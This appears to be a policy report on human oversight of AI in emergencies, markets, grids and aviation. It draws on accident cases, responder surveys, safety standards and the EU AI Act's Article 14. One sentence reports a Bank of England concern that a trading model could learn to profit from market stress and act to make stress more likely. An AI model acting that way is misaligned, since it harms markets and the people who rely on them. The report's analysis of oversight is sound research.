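The flash crash was short and did little lasting economic damage. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that AI could make real crises, in which banks stop lending to one another and sell whatever they can, happen at a similar speed. Such crises have usually taken days or weeks to build up, but with AI, they think, one could take minutes or hours.

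In one account of financial crises, a bank under stress has to choose between staying in the market and running, which means selling assets and withdrawing credit. Running loses the bank some profit if the others stay, but if they run too, the last to leave may fail. The arithmetic is the same as for deciding whether to act on a doubtful alert. If, for illustration, an unnecessary run costs 1 unit and staying too long costs 20, running has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that others will run exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A small doubt can therefore justify a run, and each run gives the remaining banks more reason to leave.

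Human committees slow this process because they have to gather information and meet. AI systems could reach the same conclusion almost at once, and each could predict that the others would too. Their speed can also help, because if they assess a shock as minor, they may buy quickly and steady the market. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to smooth out ordinary fluctuations but make rare, severe crises worse. They suggest that central banks prepare lending facilities with preset triggers, because officials who decide case by case may act too late.

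This argument is theoretical, and no crisis has yet tested it. Bank runs have also sped up without AI. In March 2023, customers encouraged by messages from one another used ordinary online banking to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Many financial firms also still keep people involved in decisions. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those shares may have risen since, and a person who has only seconds to approve a sale may slow it down very little.

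Official assessments take the risk seriously but do not predict how soon it might materialise. The Financial Stability Board, an international coordinating body for financial regulators, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that firms relying on similar models and data could all trade the same way, and that many depend on a few suppliers. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) added that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely, without anyone having intended this.

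If regulators can't tell how many firms use the same model, they will have trouble estimating how many would sell at the same time. This is a reason to rely less on officials recognising an AI-driven crisis while it is happening, and more on controls that respond to prices or losses, whatever their cause.

### Automatic pauses and their side effects

A market-wide pause gives people time to reconsider when prices move too fast, while a firm's own shutdown control, often called a kill switch, stops one faulty system and lets everyone else keep trading. Knight Capital needed a kill switch because the wider market was working normally. A limit that blocked new orders once the firm's positions exceeded a set size could have stopped its faulty trading program within minutes, before anyone had found the bad server.

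The main objection to pauses is that traders anticipate them. If traders expect the market to close after a 7% fall, those who want to sell will hurry to do so at 5%. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows with a mathematical model that this can make prices more volatile near the limit and increase the chance of reaching it. In January 2016, new rules in China paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Both limits were reached on two days in the first week, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rules. Because the limits were close together, the first pause may mainly have warned traders that the market was about to close. The case is therefore better evidence against that design than against pauses in general.

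Too many separate pauses can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. A fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it holds, so traders could not value a fund while some of those shares were halted.

Kill switches also carry risks. A firm that stops trading may be left holding shares it had meant to sell a second later, and if many firms stop together, the market loses its buyers, as it did in 2010. A shutdown control is safe only if the system can remain for a while in the resulting state. If an ambulance service switches off its call-screening software, dispatchers can work as they did before. Stopping is even riskier for aircraft and power grids than for trading firms, because nobody can pause an aircraft in flight, and disconnecting power plants for safety may cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

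### Time, authority and visibility in the five cases

| Event | Time available | Who could decide | What people could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | 43 seconds from the controller's instruction | Disputed between controller and TCAS | The controller could not see TCAS instructions |
| 2003 blackout | About an hour from the first tree-related line loss | FirstEnergy's operators | The alarm software had stopped |
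| Iberian blackout | 57 seconds from the rapid voltage rise, or longer from earlier signs | Red Eléctrica's operators, within market rules | The shortfall in reactive power |
| Flash crash | 13 minutes from the start of the sales to the pause | The exchange's software, for the pause | Why prices were falling |
| Knight Capital | No fixed deadline, but losses of $10 million a minute | Knight's staff | Which server was at fault |

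Clear authority did little by itself to prevent these failures. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and the time to cut power to part of Cleveland, but did not know they needed to. Knight's staff also had authority and knew within minutes that something was wrong, but had no agreed procedure for stopping it. In Spain, operators could not connect the remaining reactors during the final minute, no matter how well they understood the problem. Requiring a human to approve an AI system's actions would not have addressed any of these problems.

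The cases also suggest that when people have only seconds to act, they need to have settled beforehand what the machine may do and who follows whose instructions. When they have an hour, better information may be enough, because they can still discuss what to do. The Iberian operators needed both. An automatic switch could have helped in the last minute, and a better display could have helped much earlier in the morning.

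### Hindsight and the emergencies nobody investigates

Readers of the Überlingen timeline know which instruction was right, but the Tupolev's crew had to decide within a few seconds at night, with a controller who sounded certain, a manual that favoured following his instructions and a descent already under way. One way to reduce this hindsight bias is to retell events using only what each person knew at the time. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, rebuilt the timeline this way from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller.

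Hindsight also makes warning signs stand out. The voltage swings on the morning of the Iberian blackout look ominous now, but operators may have seen similar ones on days without a blackout. Judging whether they should have acted at 10:30 requires knowing how often such mornings end safely and what it would cost to start extra plants each time.

Accident reports are also a biased sample, because investigators rarely examine emergencies that a team handled well. Suppose operators overrule an automatic system in 1,000 emergencies, are right in 980 of them and cause an accident in the other 20. The investigation files would contain only those 20 cases, in all of which a person wrongly overruled the machine. A reader might conclude that people should never overrule it, although they were right 98% of the time. The same bias can make machines look worse than they are, because alarm software that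 works correctly rarely prompts an investigation.

A few successes are recorded. EPRI mentions a seven-second fault on the Swedish grid in 2022, during which 35 voltage-control devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped to prevent a collapse. Spain's manually operated reactors could not respond this way. Few people outside the industry have heard of the Swedish incident.

Even a long investigation may not settle the causes. The Iberian panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. After the flash crash, regulators' staff focused on the large selling program. Five years later, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the fall. An organisation that wants to learn how well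 its people and machines work together would do better to log every disagreement between them, including those that caused no harm, than to wait for a disaster.

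## What responders say in interviews and surveys

Responders run into many faults that never cause an accident, so investigators never hear of them. Interviews can reveal these faults. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians in June and July 2025, for 22 to 63 minutes each. Twelve were basic emergency medical technicians (EMTs), who averaged 2.4 years of experience, four were advanced EMTs, and nine were paramedics, who averaged 14 years.

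### Losing information on the way to the hospital

Nineteen of the 25 responders had learned to expect garbled information from dispatch, and one compared it to the game of telephone. Another described hearing over the radio that a patient was unresponsive, then reading seconds later in the call notes that the patient was having seizures. The crew then has to prepare for both while driving. Clinicians also keep much of the patient's information in their heads until the handover at the hospital. One said that a radio report can drop out when the ambulance passes under a bridge. Another said that hospital staff had not taken the report seriously and replied "waiting room" when the patient arrived.

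Crews use the radio and the phone throughout a call. On the drive they also use a computer in the vehicle, navigation and apps that list treatment protocols. They use translation apps when they first reach the patient, and heart monitors, ventilators and automatic CPR devices during treatment. Hou and colleagues judge that 16 of the 18 technologies the clinicians named need both eyes and hands. Reading even excellent advice on a screen therefore takes time away from looking at the patient. Most experiments on AI advice don't capture this problem, because the participants have little else to look at.

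AI played a small part in these calls. Six clinicians used it for ambulance work, such as writing reports or reading up on a topic. They used general chatbots only after the patient had reached hospital, but sometimes used specialised tools for searching the medical literature during treatment. One EMT knew of dispatch services that use AI to interpret what callers say, but said callers ended up getting only a few very basic questions from it.

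### Which tasks they would hand over first

Staff in 911 centres want AI to start with routine work. In the State of AI in Public Safety survey, which Carey reported in December 2026, 740 emergency communications professionals said it should start with call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. A 2025 survey of 1,379 people in the field also found demand for automated triage. According to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 55% wanted translation, 49% automated triage and 41% transcription. Security Today (2026) reports that 51% of first responders in another US survey already used AI for administrative tasks, often to summarise reports.

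The ambulance clinicians also wanted help with paperwork, which they found draining, but most of their ideas were clinical. Hou and colleagues sorted the suggestions into 11 groups. Three are clerical: transcribing speech, recording when things happened and writing reports. The other eight include prompting the next step of a protocol, calculating a dose, interpreting a heart tracing, suggesting a diagnosis and checking a drug before a tired clinician gives it.

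Ten of the 11 suggestions would apply during assessment, treatment and the drive to the hospital, and few would apply on arrival or at first contact. This list contradicts a statement by Hou and colleagues that clinicians rarely imagined AI helping with assessment and treatment at the scene. The list also has a weakness, because the researchers matched suggestions to stages partly by their own judgement and did not report how many clinicians made each one.

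The interviewers had also asked the clinicians to imagine an AI that was 100% accurate. The list is therefore useful for identifying where crews need help, but it doesn't reliably show what they would accept from a real product. A paramedic might welcome a perfect dose checker but switch off one that flagged every tenth correct dose.

Errors in clerical tasks can be dangerous too. If software mistranslates "he isn't breathing normally" as "he is breathing normally", a dispatcher may miss a cardiac arrest. Call-takers can check a transcript by replaying the recording, but they have no quick way to check a translation from a language they don't speak. This makes translation, the most popular choice in 2025, one of the harder tasks to supervise.

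Handing over non-emergency calls could also help with emergencies. EMS1 reports from the 2025 survey that the same staff answer both kinds of call in 79% of centres, so a call about a noisy neighbour occupies someone who might be needed for a cardiac arrest. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, reports that AI tools reduced non-emergency calls by an average of 36% in Monterey County and by up to 40% at another centre, Jeffcom 911. It interviewed 14 leaders of 911 services and visited four sites, aiming to show local officials how to use AI effectively. A fall in calls does not show whether the software dealt with the callers properly. A person or a system must also first decide that a call is not an emergency, a difficulty Seattle's dispatchers also face with the nurse line.

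### What "42% of centres" means

In the survey of 740, 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. That share includes centres that had only begun to compare products as well as those where software monitors every call. The 2025 survey also reported 42%, but for respondents who were not yet using AI and were interested in it, so the matching figures do not mean that nothing had changed. Only 4% of centres in that earlier survey used automated tools to screen calls.

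If the 740 respondents were a random sample, chance alone would move the 42% by less than four percentage points either way. Self-selection could move it much further. If centres interested in AI were twice as likely to answer as other centres, a true share of 27% would appear as 42%.

Sponsorship is another reason for caution. According to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025), the 2025 survey was a joint project of NENA, the professional association for 911 staff, and Carbyne, which makes the call-answering software used in New Orleans. Mark43, which sells software to police and other emergency services, announced the results that Security Today published. A supplier can run an honest survey, but it chooses the questions and has customers on its mailing list. The same caution applies to the 42% figure unless its sponsor is independent of the industry.

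### Worries before and after using AI

Hou and colleagues counted how many of the 25 ambulance clinicians raised each concern.

| Concern | Clinicians | What they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented answers | 19 | AI "hallucinations", among other errors |
| More mental load and distraction | 15 | Staring at a phone while talking to a patient |
| No human judgement or feel for the scene | 13 | Missing what a person senses on entering a home |
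| Patient privacy | 13 | Whether a system would comply with US health privacy law |
| Loss of autonomy | 11 | Becoming "bodies that move other bodies around" |
| Errors in the data entered | 10 | Leaving out a vital sign or asking a leading question |
| Liability | 9 | Taking the blame when the AI names the wrong protocol |
| Bias | 9 | Missing heart attacks in women because the data came mostly from men |
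| Overreliance and loss of skill | 9 | Newer staff who never learn to judge for themselves |
| Failure in the field | 7 | A lost connection, after which no crew would trust the device |

These counts are minimums, because a clinician who never mentioned liability may have been talking about something else. Even if the sample were random and every clinician had answered a direct question, nine out of 25 would be compatible with between about 20% and 56% of the workforce.

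Worries about teamwork appear more in the clinicians' stories than in the counts. Typically one partner assesses and treats the patient while the other talks to the family. Regular partners develop silent signals. One paramedic said that when a partner's attitude suddenly changes, you go along first and work out the reason later. Hou and colleagues infer that an AI recommendation could disrupt this coordination by making someone stop and deliberate when the crew needs to act together. The inference is plausible, but most of the clinicians had never worked with such systems.

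For *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 emergency nurses at two hospitals in Shanghai between October 2025 and January 2026. All used AI triage, monitoring or handheld devices every day, and 20 had done so for at least a year. The triage system suggests a priority based on the patient's main complaint and vital signs. Nurses said this saved time at busy hours and let them watch and reassure frightened patients and relatives. Chen and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in eight emergency departments in which AI-assisted triage shortened the average wait by 20 minutes.

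The fear about liability had come true for at least one nurse, who felt more like a doctor when using the triage system but lacked a doctor's authority to take responsibility. Other nurses had new chores because of the machines. One adjusted the monitoring system's settings after false alarms and felt "like an engineer". The nurses also reported slow triage software, failed warnings and lost data, so they needed to know how to carry on without the equipment.

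Chen and colleagues describe nurses moving from routine tasks towards judgement, because they now reviewed the system's suggestions and combined them with what they saw in the patient. The fear of only carrying out the system's instructions had not come true in the same way for them. But head nurses had helped choose the candidates for the study, which may have kept out the harshest critics or made the others more polite.

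One nurse used to keep constant watch on the readings of patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Now an alarm sounds when a reading is abnormal, and the nurse only has to decide whether it is accurate. This is a relief in a crowded department, but it can also cause the out-of-the-loop problem. If the alarm fails to sound, nothing prompts the nurse to check the readings, as happened to the operators in Ohio in 2003.

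### A pilot between the drone and the crew

Firefighters in Thailand preferred to get updates from a dedicated drone pilot rather than directly from an autonomous drone, according to *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, a position paper by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues that draws on interviews and field trials. One coordinator explained that the drone's alerts were sometimes ambiguous, so the team waited for a pilot to confirm them before acting. Boonyard and colleagues do not report how many firefighters held this view or how long a confirmation takes. When a fire is spreading quickly, waiting for confirmation could do more harm than acting on the occasional false alert.

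This preference seems to conflict with the ambulance clinicians' main complaint that information gets worse each time a person passes it on. Both groups may want someone who has seen the evidence and can answer questions about it. A pilot watching the video can say whether a hot spot is a fire or a tin roof in the sun, but clinicians can't question a dispatcher's code for "major injury". A paramedic in a remote area told Hou and colleagues about wanting a helicopter for a critical patient. The paramedic could reach the incoming crew only through a third person, and a colleague who had not yet seen the patient refused the request. Adding a person helped the firefighters but made communication worse in this case, probably because the go-between could pass on the paramedic's findings but not defend them.

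The groups also differ over sound. Hou and colleagues suggest that spoken output could leave a crew's eyes free, and eight of the clinicians' 11 ideas could use it. In the Thai field trials, several firefighters found the drone's lights easy to interpret but said its audio messages were ambiguous and added to information overload. An objection from people who tried a device deserves more weight than an untested suggestion, though conditions in a burning building differ from those in an ambulance. Suppliers of ambulance software that speaks should at least test it with the siren on and the radio busy.

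### What people cannot report about themselves

Interviews are much better at finding problems than at measuring them. If one in five clinicians had met a problem and would mention it, at least one of 25 randomly chosen interviewees would almost certainly bring it up. If only one in 20 would, there would be a 28% chance that nobody did. Hou and colleagues heard no new themes after the 20th interview, which suggests that they had found the common problems among people like those they recruited. They recruited through professional networks and personal referrals, so they could still have missed groups with different problems, such as crews in very remote areas.

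Responders cannot report failures they did not notice. One Shanghai nurse recalled that the triage system gave inaccurate information for a patient with several illnesses, and that the nurse then decided the patient's priority without it. Because such accounts include only the errors people caught, they make human checking look more reliable than it is.

Most of the Shanghai nurses said they checked the AI's results by hand, and one insisted that nurses must not be "completely led by the AI". However, nursing students and nurses in the Ohio State experiment could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Another Shanghai nurse said that entering the data and reviewing the suggestion was "very fast", which could mean that nurses used their expertise to assess the suggestion quickly or that they accepted it automatically. Only a record of what the nurses changed and what later happened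 to the patients could show which.

Opinions about tools people have never used are even weaker evidence. The ambulance clinicians were mostly judging hypothetical products, and experience might make them more or less favorable. Trauma providers who saw the same kind of recommendation similarly disagreed about whether it helped. The five design principles that Hou and colleagues draw from the interviews are therefore proposals to test.

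The 740 emergency communications professionals broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers. They know better than anyone how much of a call depends on calming the caller, but replacement also depends on future technology and city budgets, and their own jobs are at stake. Their answer is therefore better evidence of how staff would react to an attempt to replace them than of whether it would succeed.

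## Standards and laws on response times, alarms and human oversight

Standards and laws determine how fast staff must work and how much control they must have over a machine. Most limits on response times and alarms predate modern AI. The newer rules on AI require human oversight but set few numerical limits.

### Fifteen seconds to answer, 150 to the first compression

Under NENA's standard for US 911 centres, staff must answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds and should answer 95% within 20, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. Answer time is measured from when the call arrives to when two-way communication can begin. Centres check their figures at least once a month. NENA consulted two other standards bodies so that their rules would agree, according to its *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*.

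A state can require compliance, which NENA cannot do. In a report, the Los Angeles police describe the 15-second standard as "state-mandated" (LAPD, 2026). The department answered 2.40 million of the about 2.95 million 911 calls it received in 2024. Nearly one in five went unanswered, presumably in many cases because the caller hung up.

Other cities have also struggled to answer emergency calls quickly. Portland answered only 48% of calls within 20 seconds in 2024, according to the City of Portland's *Emergency Call Answer Time*. Atlanta answered 83% within 15 seconds, while nearby Cobb County answered about 95%, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* (2025).

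AI could make this measure misleading, because software that answers at once can begin two-way communication. A centre could then arguably meet the standard while callers still waited for a person. The software in New Orleans answers only calls made near a known crash, but a centre that used AI to answer every call would also need to measure how long callers waited for someone who could send help.

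Another standard, NFPA 1225, covers what happens after the call is answered. NFPA Journal (2023), published by the US fire-safety body that issues the standard, reports that centres following it took an average of 1 minute 18 seconds to process a call, while centres that followed no standard took nearly 7 minutes. Adopting the standard may not have caused the difference, because well-staffed centres may be more likely to adopt one.

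For cardiac arrest, the American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* sets a voluntary benchmark of less than 150 seconds from receiving the call to the first chest compression directed by the call-taker. A training toolkit by Laerdal (2024), a maker of resuscitation mannequins, divides that time into stages, also voluntary, with the address known within 30 seconds and the arrest recognised within 90.

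In the 406 calls described at the start, the service comfortably met the recognition goal but missed the compression benchmark by more than a minute and a half. That benchmark is a median, so a service can meet it even if nearly half of its patients wait far longer than 150 seconds.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

The two main guides to alarms at refineries, chemical plants and similar sites are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, from a UK-based association of companies that use industrial equipment. Both are voluntary, though safety regulators often treat them as good practice. Under both, an operator should get an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. The most an operator can manage, according to ISA-18.2, is about two every ten minutes. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, which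 should happen in less than about 1% of ten-minute periods.

A 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows why such limits exist. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two to three seconds.

These limits cover the number of alarms but not how many are right. A detector that raises six alerts an hour would stay within the target even if only 4.5% of them were right, as in the earlier calculations, and the operator would deal with about 21 false alarms for every real event. A control room whose alarm software has stopped, as in Ohio in 2003, would also meet the limits, because it would have no alarms.

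AI can also add work that the limits don't cover. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. A risk score that rises slowly over an afternoon may not qualify, even though the operator keeps checking it. A plant that adds AI would need to count such signals as well as alarms to know how often the software interrupts its staff.

### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

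A common convention among nuclear regulators in Europe is that a safety plan should not rely on a person to act in the first 30 minutes after a fault. In its principles, for example, the UK regulator expects automatic systems to handle faults that need a faster response. The convention applies to companies that design and run reactors, and it predates current AI.

Thirty minutes leaves a wide margin for many tasks. In the earlier calculations, the unaided team was late in 10% of cases with 15 minutes available; with 30, it would be late in about 0.4%. If the same convention had applied to the Iberian grid, operators would not have had to connect reactors by hand within 57 seconds. It would have helped FirstEnergy's operators less, because they had about an hour but no alarms to alert them that they needed to act.

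In the United States, the NRC is more flexible when operators have to back up a failed digital protection system. The company must show that the time available exceeds the time required, with a margin, and then confirm its estimate with operators in a simulator. This is harder to enforce than the fixed convention, but it tests whether a particular crew can do a particular task.

### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

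Apart from its bans, the EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Two entries in its list of high-risk uses (*Annex III*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) are most relevant here. One covers AI used as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The other covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches responders or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients.

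The list does not include trading software or air traffic control. Exchanges rely on other safeguards, such as automatic pauses. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that regulators must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software as high-risk if it listens to a live call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, which would cover a system like Copenhagen's. The classification applies even when a person makes the final decision, so an organisation can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems merely by adding someone to approve the output.

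Under the draft, software that transcribes an emergency call is not high-risk, even if it picks out relevant keywords, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. The distinction may be slight in practice, because a transcript that shows "not breathing" in bold may influence a call-taker almost as much as an alert would, and a transcription error could hide those words. However, the draft treats real-time translation between a transport control centre and drivers as high-risk.

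The draft also exempts a display that shows an incident commander casualties' locations and body temperatures, as long as it does not rank the casualties. The experiments with nurses and trauma providers give mixed support for separating information from advice in this way.

For infrastructure, the draft focuses on AI that directly protects people or equipment from physical harm, and excludes systems that only inform staff or improve efficiency. It also covers only operators that a national government has formally designated as critical. Software that balances a grid to save money might therefore not be covered, even though a faulty sensor could lead it to overload a line.

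The amended Act may not allow that. It defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Grid-balancing software could meet the second part even if its purpose is efficiency. The Commission published its draft in May, before the amendment, so the draft does not settle the question.

### What Article 14 requires of the overseer

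Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
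- stop the system in a safe state

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not specify how quickly a person must be able to step in or what share of errors that person must catch. For certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no comparable rule for systems that rank emergency calls, where a second check could take longer than a patient can safely wait.

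Awareness of automation bias does little to help people who can't tell when the machine is wrong, which was the difficulty in the Ohio State experiment. Rastogi and colleagues found that even telling people when the AI had low confidence helped only a little. A supplier could therefore warn users about automation bias and still leave them unable to correct the system.

The stop button required by Article 14 has a similar limit. It must halt the system in a safe state, but stopping the software safely may still leave the grid unsafe. A grid operator who switches off the software in the middle of a disturbance has perhaps a minute to take over its work.

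### No high-risk duties until December 2027

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency calls and infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as triage software that counts as a medical device.

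Many systems will have longer to comply, because the duties apply to a system already on the market before they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public ambulance service could therefore use an existing call-listening system for more than three and a half years from now before Article 14 applied to it, and a private grid company could use an unchanged system indefinitely without Article 14 ever applying.

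The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to technical standards and national supervisory bodies not being ready on time. Without it, companies would have had to comply before there were standards explaining how. The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

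The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), advises emergency call centres that they will need to review some of their practices.

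### Guidance for power plants, water works and factories

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart led the work. The guidance is more specific than Article 14 about what can go wrong in a control room.

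The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can get worse before anyone notices it. They also recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should learn to check an AI system's output against an independent source, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Operators in the Ohio blackout needed such a source because their alarm software had failed.

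In the same guidance, CISA and its partners also warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause further errors. They advise comparing the number of false alarms with the base rate of real events, but they give no limit. Their worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, has numerical targets for network use, downtime and maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

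The agencies said large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment, because they can produce plausible but false information. Language models have become much more capable in the year since then. The agencies did not propose a test for when a model is reliable enough, so an operator has no clear basis for deciding that the warning is out of date.

The agencies advise testing the AI first in a separate test installation and then on realistic equipment before it goes into live use. These tests can show whether the software responds too slowly or works badly with older machines. The agencies do not ask plants to measure whether an operator notices a staged AI error and corrects it in time.

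### Aviation's levels of teaming

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how people and the system share decisions and authority.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather and interpret information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose an action | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under a person's direction | Full |
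| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, towards a shared goal | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | Limited, when the system alerts the person |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers levels 1 and 2. At level 2B, the person and the AI should share an understanding of the situation and be able to redistribute tasks as it changes. Inagaki's analysis of aborted takeoffs supports this flexibility.

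Regulators can use the levels as common terms, but the levels don't show whether a team is safe. A pilot with full authority at level 2A may have 20 minutes to correct the system or two seconds. The meta-analysis of simulator experiments suggests that recovery becomes harder when automation moves from interpreting information to choosing actions. That is roughly the step from 1A to 1B, where the person's formal authority stays the same. Real cockpits may also be hard to classify, as airlines found with earlier scales of automation.

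### Must anyone prove that the person can catch the error?

| Rule | Whom it covers | Written with AI in mind? | Requires proof that a person can catch the machine's error in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NENA answering times | US 911 centres, binding where a state requires it | No | No |
| Cardiac arrest benchmarks | Emergency call centres, voluntary | No | No |
| ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 | Process plants, voluntary | No | No |
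| NRC approach to manual backup | US nuclear plants | No | Largely, through simulator tests |
| Article 14 | High-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Infrastructure operators, voluntary | Yes | No |
| EASA levels | Aviation AI in the EU, guidance | Yes | Not through the level itself |

The strictest test of the human backup thus comes from an approach designed for conventional digital systems. It mainly checks whether operators can act after a protection system fails, whereas an AI system may keep working and give confident but wrong advice.

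A regulator could still reasonably ask for such proof under Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". However, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can see whether a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether a tired operator would press it in time. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in some AI decisions, in less specific terms than Article 14.

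The number of operators such an experiment needs depends on the standard of proof. If 29 operators each faced one unexpected AI error and all corrected it in time, the result would show with 95% confidence that similar operators catch at least 90% of such errors. A large grid company could run this test alone, while a small ambulance service would probably have to share one with other services that use the same software.

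### Does oversight overlook how AI changes judgement?

Critics object that Article 14 and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, overlook how AI changes the judgement of the person overseeing it. Human review depends on the reviewer's ability to spot errors, which misleading predictions weakened in the Ohio State experiment.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has an appendix on how people and AI affect each other, but neither sets a level of joint performance that a team must reach. A method such as Joint Activity Testing could supply the missing evidence on joint performance, provided that testers also timed the responses.

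The AI Act requires suppliers to enable awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. The supplier of a call-screening system can explain its error rate but does not decide how many dispatchers work on a Saturday night. If a manager criticises dispatchers for overruling the software, the dispatchers may follow bad advice even though they know about automation bias.

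### The regulators' case for flexible rules

Regulators have good reasons to avoid setting a single response-time limit for everyone. Fifteen minutes may be ample for a hospital pharmacist but too long for a pilot. CISA and its partners note that timing requirements vary greatly between sectors and matter more when AI helps control equipment. For similar reasons, Article 14 adjusts oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A fixed limit can also reward the wrong behaviour, as when a service answers calls faster without getting help to patients any sooner.

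The July amendment dropped plans for a compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale. Instead, the Commission must publish a voluntary one by September 2027. The European Parliament and Council argue that this lets suppliers adapt monitoring to their own organisations. It also reduces paperwork. But if one supplier records every time a dispatcher overrules its software and another records only complaints, regulators will have trouble comparing the two.

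The NRC's approach shows that a rule can leave the time limit flexible and still require evidence. An ambulance service could set its own limit for correcting a wrong alert, explain why a patient could safely wait that long, and test whether its dispatchers can meet it. This would cost more than writing an oversight policy. Unlike a requirement to keep a human involved, it would also give the service a reason to reject software whose errors its staff could not catch.

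## Proposed design principles and the evidence for each

Most rules on human oversight leave suppliers and emergency services to work out how to make it effective. Four groups of researchers have proposed principles that could help. Hou and colleagues drew five from their interviews with ambulance clinicians. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) offers six guidelines for settings such as disaster response, based on earlier research and two expert workshops. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) sets out six theses for power grids, railways and air traffic, based on scenarios analysed with companies that run these networks. The National Academies named four conditions that its committee judged necessary for a human-machine team to outperform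 a person or a machine working alone.

| Source | Principles |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Support thinking that is spread across the team instead of centralising it; improve all three levels of situation awareness; preserve professional autonomy; adapt to the attention people can spare at each stage; plan for lost connections and other failures |
| Neerincx and colleagues | Anticipate events; adapt the division of tasks; prepare routines; adapt how the team shares information and carries out tasks; calibrate trust; monitor continuously |
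| Mussi and colleagues | Divide functions so that people keep a meaningful role; make the AI's reasoning transparent; design around how operators think; ensure safety, including in rare cases; let people and AI learn from each other; keep people active as automation grows |
| National Academies | People must be able to understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input, and control it in time |

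None of these works tested its list as a whole, though parts of each list are based on earlier experiments. The principles serve six needs: saving time, limiting the harm from errors, handling uncertainty, coping with stress, assigning authority and recovering from failure.

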